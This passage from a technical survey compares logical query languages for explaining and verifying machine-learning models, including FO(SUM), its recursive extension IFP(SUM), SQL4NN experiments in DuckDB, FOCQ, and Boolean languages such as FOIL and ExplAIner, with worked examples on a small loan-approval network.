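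FO(SUM) can do all this because short lists of neurons can identify the cells. Neuron p identifies the point 1 and neuron q the point 3. The pair (p,q) identifies the piece between them, and together with the constant 1.5 from the query it also identifies the point 2.5. A quantifier over cells thus becomes a few quantifiers over neurons. In a deeper network, the construction derives each layer's pieces from those of the previous layer, so the lists get longer with every layer, which is why the depth must be fixed.

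Grohe shows that the data complexity of FO(SUM) on networks with rational weights is in *uniform TC⁰*, a subclass of P. This subclass contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve in a fixed number of parallel steps, using gates that test whether at least a given number of their inputs are true. By the theorem, every FO(R_lin) query is therefore in uniform TC⁰ if the depth and the number of inputs are fixed, including whether the network ever outputs anything other than 0. Grohe calls this remarkable because the corresponding question for Boolean circuits is already hard at depth 3, but those circuits can have any number of inputs.

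The formulas the proof produces would be very long, and Grohe and colleagues leave open whether white-box querying can be useful in practice. They suggest that a database system could compute the cells once and store them as an index for later queries. It is also open whether the theorem extends from linear arithmetic to all of FO(R), or to activation functions other than ReLU.

### Adding recursion

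In their 2026 paper, Grohe and colleagues removed part of the depth restriction with IFP(SUM), which adds recursion to FO(SUM). A recursive rule defines a value for each neuron in terms of the values of other neurons. All the values start undefined. The rule is then applied in rounds, each filling in values that are still undefined and leaving the others unchanged, until a round changes nothing.

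One rule can evaluate networks of any depth. An input node gets its input value. Every other node gets its bias plus the weighted sum of the values of the nodes that feed into it, with ReLU applied at hidden neurons. For F at x = 2, the first round of applying the rule gives the input node the value 2, the second gives p the value 1 and q the value 0, and the third gives the output node the value 1.

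The joint paper defines ReLU as "if z ≥ 0 then z else 0" and treats the undefined value as smaller than every number. Read literally, this would give every hidden neuron the value 0 in the first round, and no later round could correct it. Grohe avoids the problem in his own paper by replacing 0 with 0 · z, which stays undefined until z has a value.

Some algorithms need to overwrite values. A standard shortest-path algorithm, for example, starts with rough distances and keeps improving them. Grohe and colleagues therefore define a version of IFP(SUM) that permits overwriting, and prove that it can express exactly the same queries as the original, which can simulate overwriting by storing each new value under a new time stamp.

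Recursion can produce enormous numbers. Suppose a rule gives the first node of a chain the value 2 and every later node the square of the value before it. The values are 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, and after 30 steps the value has more than a billion binary digits. The *scalar* fragment of IFP(SUM) prevents this by forbidding queries that multiply two recursively defined values or divide by such a value. The evaluation rule is still allowed, because it only multiplies recursive values by weights. Every fixed query in this fragment takes polynomial time on networks with rational weights.

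The scalar fragment can also express every model-agnostic query that takes polynomial time, provided that, after merging neurons that must always have the same value, the numerators and denominators of the weights are bounded by a polynomial in the number of neurons. Merging the two copies of q, for example, restores a single neuron with weight −1 to the output.

This condition is needed because IFP(SUM) has no variables for numbers and can do only limited calculations with them. For example, a network whose hidden layer has *a* identical neurons, each with bias 0 and incoming and outgoing weights of 1, outputs *a* at *x* = 1. Checking whether *a* is even takes little time, but no IFP(SUM) formula can express this check for all such networks, even though every weight is 1. Merging the neurons produces a single weight of *a*, which can be far larger than the number of neurons left.

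Recursion probably doesn't extend the main theorem to networks of unknown depth. The FO(R_lin) query ∃x F(x) ≠ 0, which asks whether a network ever outputs a nonzero value, is NP-complete for deep networks even with one input, so the scalar fragment of IFP(SUM) can't express it unless P = NP. Grohe and colleagues conjecture that even full IFP(SUM) can't express every FO(R_lin) query.

A more powerful kind of recursion does work. Its steps can create new elements, such as one for each linear piece of the function, instead of only assigning values to existing neurons. For a fixed number of inputs, every FO(R_lin) query then needs a number of steps proportional to the network's depth, but the steps can be very large because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth. Grohe and colleagues call this something of a "nuclear option", since without a limit on the number of steps it can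 express any computation. Steegmans (2026), a doctoral thesis on these languages, defines a variant that always terminates and can still be used to repeat the proof of the main theorem without fixing the number of layers.

### Queries in a real database

Gerarts, Steegmans and Van den Bussche (2025), in *SQL4NN*, tested the idea with DuckDB, an ordinary database system. They store a network in two tables, Node(id, bias) and Edge(src, dst, weight), and its input values in a third. An SQL query for the values of the first hidden layer could look like this:

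```
select e.dst, greatest(0, n.bias + sum(e.weight * i.val)) as val
from Edge e join Input i on e.src = i.in_id
            join Node n on n.id = e.dst
group by e.dst, n.bias
```

For the small network with input 2, the SQL query returns 1 for p and 0 for q. SQL also has recursive queries, which can evaluate networks of any depth. On a five-layer network, a recursive query was faster than a fixed sequence of five queries.

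Gerarts and colleagues timed the recursive query on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. They started from a network with 784 inputs and four layers of 10,000 hidden neurons each, and varied one quantity at a time. The running time grew linearly with the length of the input, the number of inputs evaluated together and the depth of the network. It grew quadratically with the size of the layers, as one would expect, because two neighbouring layers of 10,000 neurons have 100 million connections between them.

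They also implemented the breakpoint method for networks with one input and one hidden layer. One query computes the breakpoints and another computes the slopes between them. For a network trained to imitate a sine wave, a third query used these results to compute the integral over a full period, which should be 0. The breakpoints and slopes can also verify a bound on the output. The small network F has slope 0 before its first breakpoint and after its last, so its largest output at a breakpoint gives the bound of 2 from the previous section without checking any on/off cases.

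A short query on the Edge table finds neurons that are candidates for removal because their incoming weights are all close to zero. A neuron like this with a large positive bias still passes on an almost constant value, so removing it would change the output unless the biases in the next layer are adjusted.

A more demanding query computes a *saliency map*, which shows how much each pixel matters to the classification of a handwritten digit. It sets each of the 784 pixels to zero in turn and compares the outputs. A pixel that is already zero therefore gets a score of zero, even if the classification depends on it staying dark. The complete query took too long for interactive use on the laptop, so Gerarts and colleagues ran the 784 evaluations as separate SQL queries from a Python program.

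These tests show that a standard database can evaluate networks of moderate size and inspect their weights. They give much weaker evidence that SQL can be used for verification, because the breakpoint method handles only networks with a single input and one hidden layer. The system does not implement the general construction with cells.

### A related logic without division

Soeteman, ten Cate and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Relational Programs*, use a similar logic for programs that work on databases rather than query a trained network. Every entry in these databases carries a vector of numbers, and the programs combine database operations with small neural networks that transform these vectors. One such program can turn a table of customers and orders into a graph and then run a neural network on it.

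Soeteman and colleagues define a logic called FOCQ to describe what the programs can compute. Like FO(SUM), it has variables for the elements of a finite structure and sums over their weights, but it has no division, and its sums can't have a formula as a condition. Its terms use only addition, multiplication, sums, maxima and a test for equality.

Two of the three queries on the small network can still be written under these restrictions. ReLU(z) is the maximum of z and 0, and instead of summing only over neurons connected to the input, a query can multiply each term by 1 if there is a connection and 0 if not. FOCQ can therefore evaluate a network of known depth and find the neurons that the network doesn't need on a given input.

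FOCQ cannot express the integral of the function a network computes. For a fixed graph, every FOCQ term is made up of polynomials in the weights. But if a neuron ReLU(wx + b) with positive w switches on somewhere between 0 and 1, its integral over that interval is (w + b)²/(2w), which is not a polynomial because it divides by w.

The restrictions suit programs that must learn from data. On a fixed database, a program's output changes continuously with its trainable parameters, as the usual training methods require. A condition such as "if b(u) > 0 then 1 else 0" would make the output jump. Soeteman and colleagues proved that FOCQ corresponds exactly to their programs with ReLU networks and a simple final yes/no test. On ordered databases without numerical weights, FOCQ expresses exactly the queries in uniform TC⁰.

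## How do the Boolean and real-valued designs compare on the same questions?

Both designs can take questions about the loan model, because a small ReLU network computes it. Let s = J + H + 2G and

F(J,H,G) = ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2).

When every feature is 0 or 1, F matches the bank's rule, with a value of 1 if s is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. FOIL and ExplAIner cover only these eight inputs and partial versions of them. FO(R_lin) and FO(SUM) also cover inputs such as (½,1,0), where F is ½. For these two languages, suppose the bank accepts an applicant if F is at least ½.

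In the table, "yes" means that one fixed formula expresses the question for all the models in the first row.

| | FOIL | ExplAIner | FO(R_lin) | FO(SUM) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered by one formula | any number of yes/no features | any number of yes/no features | a fixed number of real features | ReLU networks with a fixed number of inputs and a fixed depth |
| Is this a sufficient reason? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
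| Is it a minimum one? | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Is this a nearest counterfactual? | no | yes, by number of changes | yes, by a linear distance | yes, by a linear distance |
| Is the decision robust to small changes? | only for a limit written into the formula | yes | yes | yes |
| What is the average output? | no | no, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses | no | yes |

A linear distance between two inputs is either the sum of their differences or the largest difference. The first four answers for FO(SUM) follow from the theorem that FO(SUM) can express every FO(R_lin) query on networks with a fixed depth and number of inputs. Grohe notes that the theorem also holds for networks that come with a particular input. The four questions need this version because they concern one applicant.

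To express a sufficient reason in FO(R_lin), the user supplies the applicant a and a marker mᵢ for each feature, which is 1 if the feature belongs to the reason and 0 if it doesn't. The formula requires that every x with

mᵢ = 0 ∨ xᵢ = aᵢ for each i

gets the same decision as a. The size of the reason is the sum of the markers, so a minimum reason is one for which no markers with a smaller sum would work.

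For robustness in ExplAIner, a second full instance y can set the limit. The formula

Full(x) ∧ Full(y) ∧ ∀z (LEH(x,z,y) → (AllPos(x) ↔ AllPos(z)))

means that every input at least as close to x as y is gets the same decision as x. For x = (1,1,1), it is true if y is one change away and false if y is two changes away. FOIL can express robustness to one change, or to two with a longer formula, but it can't take the limit from the user. If it could, it could also define nearest counterfactuals: y is one if it gets the opposite decision and x is robust up to one change fewer than y.

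The entry for ExplAIner's average needs a separate argument. A Boolean model's average output is the share of inputs it accepts, so one question about the average is whether the model accepts more than half of its inputs. Evaluating any fixed ExplAIner formula on Boolean circuits is a problem in the polynomial hierarchy. Answering the majority question for circuits is as hard as counting the inputs they accept, and by a theorem of Seinosuke Toda, an efficient way to count would solve every problem in the hierarchy efficiently. An ExplAIner formula for the majority question would therefore make the hierarchy collapse. A formula that only had to work on decision trees would have the same consequence, because every Boolean function has a decision tree, though possibly a huge one, and the formula's answer depends only on the function.

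### Fixing the number of features

FO(R_lin) can define minimum reasons in the table and FOIL can't because FO(R_lin) is used with a fixed number of features, not because it uses real numbers. With three features, FOIL can define minimum reasons too, by listing the possible sizes. It can also express that the loan model accepts more than half of its inputs, by stating that there are five different accepted ones. FO(R_lin) can compute the proportion, 5/8, by adding up the eight values of F and dividing by 8.

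For any fixed number of yes/no features, both designs can express all the questions in the table, although the formulas for the average grow exponentially with the number of features. With real-valued features, this no longer holds for the average, because FO(R_lin) can't add up infinitely many values.

A FOIL formula works for any number of features because each variable stands for a partial instance rather than a single feature. In FO(R_lin), each variable stands for one number, and the symbol F takes a fixed number of arguments. Grohe and colleagues list as an open question how to design flexible languages that don't require the number of inputs to be fixed in advance, and they mention FOIL and its successor for decision trees in connection with it.

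FO(SUM) is in between. In Grohe's version, the input values are weights attached to the input nodes, so a single term can evaluate networks of a known depth with any number of inputs. A variable can also range over the input nodes, so a formula can check that flipping any single yes/no input of a given applicant leaves the decision unchanged, however many inputs there are. But this approach can't quantify over all possible inputs, because a variable stands for one node, not a set of values.

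### Translating FOIL into FO(R_lin)

For any fixed number of features n, every FOIL query has an equivalent in FO(R_lin). The following translation only requires rewriting FOIL's few symbols, though it does not come from any of the papers.

Represent each partial instance x by n real variables x₁, …, xₙ, and let the number 2 stand for ⊥. The translation then works as follows:

- The condition Inst(x), that x is a partial instance, becomes "each xᵢ is 0, 1 or 2".
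- x ⊆ y becomes "each xᵢ is 2 or equals yᵢ".
- x = y becomes "each xᵢ equals yᵢ".
- Pos(x) becomes "each xᵢ is 0 or 1, and F(x₁, …, xₙ) ≥ ½".
- ∃x φ becomes ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ (Inst(x) ∧ φ′), where φ′ is the translation of φ.
- ∀x φ becomes ∀x₁ … ∀xₙ (Inst(x) → φ′).

The connectives stay as they are. The result is linear because no two variables are multiplied. F's behavior on inputs other than 0 and 1 doesn't matter, because Pos excludes them.

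For example, AllPos is true of x when every full instance y with x ⊆ y satisfies Pos(y). The partial instance (1,1,⊥) becomes x = (1,1,2). Since x₃ is 2, the condition x ⊆ y requires y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 1 but leaves y₃ open. Since y must be full, y₃ is 0 or 1. In both cases s is at least 2, so F is 1 and AllPos is true.

Minimum sufficient reasons require comparing sizes. For this, add a real variable dᵢ for each feature of x, with the condition

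(xᵢ = 2 ∧ dᵢ = 0) ∨ (xᵢ ≠ 2 ∧ dᵢ = 1).

The sum d₁ + … + dₙ is then the number of defined features. With similar indicators eᵢ for y, x ≼ y becomes

d₁ + … + dₙ ≤ e₁ + … + eₙ.

The indicators of (1,1,⊥) are 1, 1 and 0, which sum to 2. Those of (⊥,⊥,1) are 0, 0 and 1, which sum to 1, so the second reason is smaller. With this addition, the translation covers all of ExplAIner, because AllPos and AllNeg can be defined from Pos.

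This doesn't contradict the proof that FOIL can't define minimum reasons, because the translation produces a new formula for each n.

### What the translation costs

The length of the translated formula grows only in proportion to n, but each quantifier in the original becomes n quantifiers over real numbers. Checking that a reason is minimum requires considering every smaller candidate z and, for each one, its completions w. Together, z and w take 2n real variables, which is 60 for an application with 30 features and 1,568 for a 784-pixel image, and the indicators add more. The computation needed for quantifier elimination grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the method soon becomes unusable.

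A SAT solver searching for a smaller reason on a decision tree can also take exponential time, but it works directly with features that have three possible values. A general elimination procedure treats the same features as real numbers and has to derive from the formula that only three values are possible.

A better algorithm for real arithmetic wouldn't remove the difficulty entirely. Some FOIL queries are NP-hard to evaluate on decision trees, and translating them into real arithmetic takes little time. A method that evaluated the translated formulas in time polynomial in n and the size of the tree would therefore also evaluate those NP-hard queries in polynomial time.

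### Two meanings of "polynomial"

The complexity results for the two designs are hard to compare because they hold different quantities fixed.

| Language and models | Fixed | Can grow | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FOIL on decision trees | the query | the tree and its number of features | some level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| ExplAIner on models with fast AllPos and AllNeg | the query | the model and its number of features | a fixed number of NP-oracle calls |
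| FO(R_lin) on functions defined without quantifiers | the query and the number of inputs | the formula that defines F | polynomial time |
| FO(SUM) on networks with rational weights | the query | the network and its weights | uniform TC⁰, within polynomial time |

A growing number of features makes querying harder in both designs, so this table doesn't show that real-valued models are easier to query. If the number of features were fixed for FOIL too, the number of partial instances, 3ⁿ, would be a constant, and a program could evaluate every FOIL query in polynomial time by trying them all. If the number of inputs can grow, even simple linear questions about ReLU networks with one hidden layer are NP-hard.

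For models with few inputs and many layers, exact answers are much easier to compute when the features are discrete. One example is the question of whether a network with a single input ever outputs anything other than 0. If the input is a yes/no feature, running the network on both values answers the question, however deep the network is, whereas if the input is a real number, the question is NP-complete for networks of unrestricted depth.

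The bound for FO(SUM) applies to a fixed formula, but evaluating a deeper network takes a new formula, and the theorem doesn't limit how quickly these formulas grow.

### Counting, distance and missing features

ExplAIner can compare how many features two partial instances define, but counting accepted inputs would require an extension like the one Arenas and colleagues proposed for FOIL. FO(SUM) can count neurons and compute integrals without an extension.

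However, an integral may not give the average a user wants. For the loan network, the average over the eight applicants whose features are all 0 or 1 is 5/8, or 0.625. The average over all inputs between 0 and 1 is 35/48, or about 0.729, because the integral also includes fractional values for features such as having a job or a guarantor. If the features are yes/no, the FO(SUM) query should add up the eight outputs instead of integrating. The integral is appropriate for measurements, provided that all values within the chosen ranges are equally likely.

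Distances differ in the same way. In the Boolean model, the rejected applicants nearest to (1,1,1) are two changes away. In the real-valued version, the bank rejects an input if s is below 1.5. Removing the guarantor reduces s from 4 to 2, and reducing the job feature by slightly more than ½ then brings s below 1.5. The sum of the differences can therefore be arbitrarily close to 1.5, but no rejected input is at exactly that distance. If the user requires each feature to be 0 or 1, the distance is 2 again, because the sum of the differences then equals the number of changes.

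FO(R_lin) can therefore express both kinds of distance, while a Boolean language can't recover a difference in income once income has been converted to yes/no features. Someone still has to choose the scale, because adding differences in years of age to differences in dollars of income treats one year as equal to one dollar unless the query weights them differently.

FOIL and ExplAIner have partial instances built in. The real numbers have no undefined element, so the translation uses 2 to mark an undefined feature, which works only because no yes/no feature has that value. A real-valued feature may actually equal 2, so the user needs a separate marker, as in the formula for sufficient reasons above. The user should also limit the range of each feature left open. Otherwise, an open income feature includes negative incomes, and a reason that holds for all actual applicants may fail.

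Real-valued languages also let a user restrict a feature to a range, lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ, rather than giving its exact value or leaving it missing. The user can then ask whether every applicant within certain ranges gets the loan. FO(R_lin) can express this test directly for a fixed number of features.

The designs also differ in how they treat outputs. FOIL and ExplAIner are built for yes/no decisions, and Arenas and colleagues leave models with more than two classes to future work. Grohe and colleagues explain that FO(R) represents a network with ten outputs using ten function symbols. Expressing "the network chooses class 3" takes nine comparisons, one with each of the other outputs.

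### The case for each design

The strongest argument for the Boolean design is that it separates a question from the method of answering it. The formula for a minimum sufficient reason is the same for a decision tree, a d-DNNF circuit and a Horn formula, and only the procedures for AllPos and AllNeg change. SAT solvers can then search for the answer. Arenas and colleagues also expect a common language to make optimisation easier, since different explanations share parts, so software could reuse the results of AllPos and AllNeg checks. They conceded in the FOIL paper that allowing only yes/no features may be a limitation when a model has many numerical or categorical features.

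Grohe argues for the real-valued design partly from how data scientists work. Their projects produce many models, and platforms such as MLflow can search the models' descriptions but offer little help with searching by behavior. One of Grohe's example queries checks whether changing one feature, with the others held constant, ever changes the output by more than ε. This query needs a numerical output, because a change in a yes/no decision has no size to compare with ε.

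But fixing the number of inputs is most inconvenient when searching through many models. Suppose a bank wants to find every model in its collection that ignores the applicant's age. If the features are yes/no, one FOIL formula covers all the models, and the bank only has to mark the age feature in each. FO(R_lin) needs a separate formula for each number of inputs, and FO(SUM) needs one for each combination of input count and network depth. FO(SUM) is better suited to searching by structure, because a single query can count the weights of any network.

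Fidelity to the model matters more than convenience if the meaning depends on the numbers. But FO(R) is mainly a benchmark, and FO(SUM) queries are likely to be very complex. Fidelity is therefore a stronger reason to use the small linear fragments that verification tools and REASONX can already handle than to use either full language.

None of the four papers that set out these languages reports an experiment testing both designs on the same questions. The published timings don't provide this comparison either, because those for the Boolean prototypes come from logical queries on decision trees, while those for SQL come mostly from evaluating neural networks. The translation would make a fair test possible, since both kinds of software could answer the same question about the same tree.

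### Which design suits which model?

ExplAIner is the best fit for a decision tree on categorical data, such as employment status or region. Each category can become a yes/no feature with no loss of distance information, and the tree allows fast AllPos and AllNeg checks. These checks should exclude impossible combinations, such as an applicant who lives in two regions.

For a decision tree on measurements, the better design depends on the question. Real numbers are best for finding a nearest counterfactual. If the distance is linear, a program can solve one linear program for each leaf with the opposite decision, which takes polynomial time even as the number of features grows. If the nearest point lies on an excluded boundary, the program can still report the limiting distance. Smallest sufficient reasons are NP-hard to find even on trees with only yes/no features, so real arithmetic does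 not remove the difficulty. The Boolean design is a better fit here because the exact conversion to intervals makes it possible to use a SAT solver. The size of a reason should then be the number of original features it uses, not the number of bits.

A binarised network with yes/no inputs is a Boolean model, so FOIL and ExplAIner can describe it without loss. But ExplAIner's limit on solver calls doesn't apply to such networks in general, unless P = NP. This is because AllNeg is true of the completely undefined instance exactly when the network rejects every input, and deciding whether a binarised network accepts any input is NP-complete. A user can still write the question in ExplAIner and then compile a small network into a circuit, or use a SAT solver directly to test a single reason. If only the weights are binary and the inputs are measurements, the model needs a real-valued language.

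For a ReLU network whose inputs are measurements, the practical choice today is the universal fragment of FO(R_lin). It covers robustness and bounds on the output, and verification tools support it. FO(SUM), or SQL in practice, is the better choice for questions about neurons and weights. Grohe and colleagues note that when the network's depth and number of inputs are fixed, FO(SUM) can also express which input activates a chosen neuron most strongly, which no black-box language can express. If the network's inputs are all yes/no features, ExplAIner can express questions about its decisions, but checking even one sufficient reason is coNP-complete.
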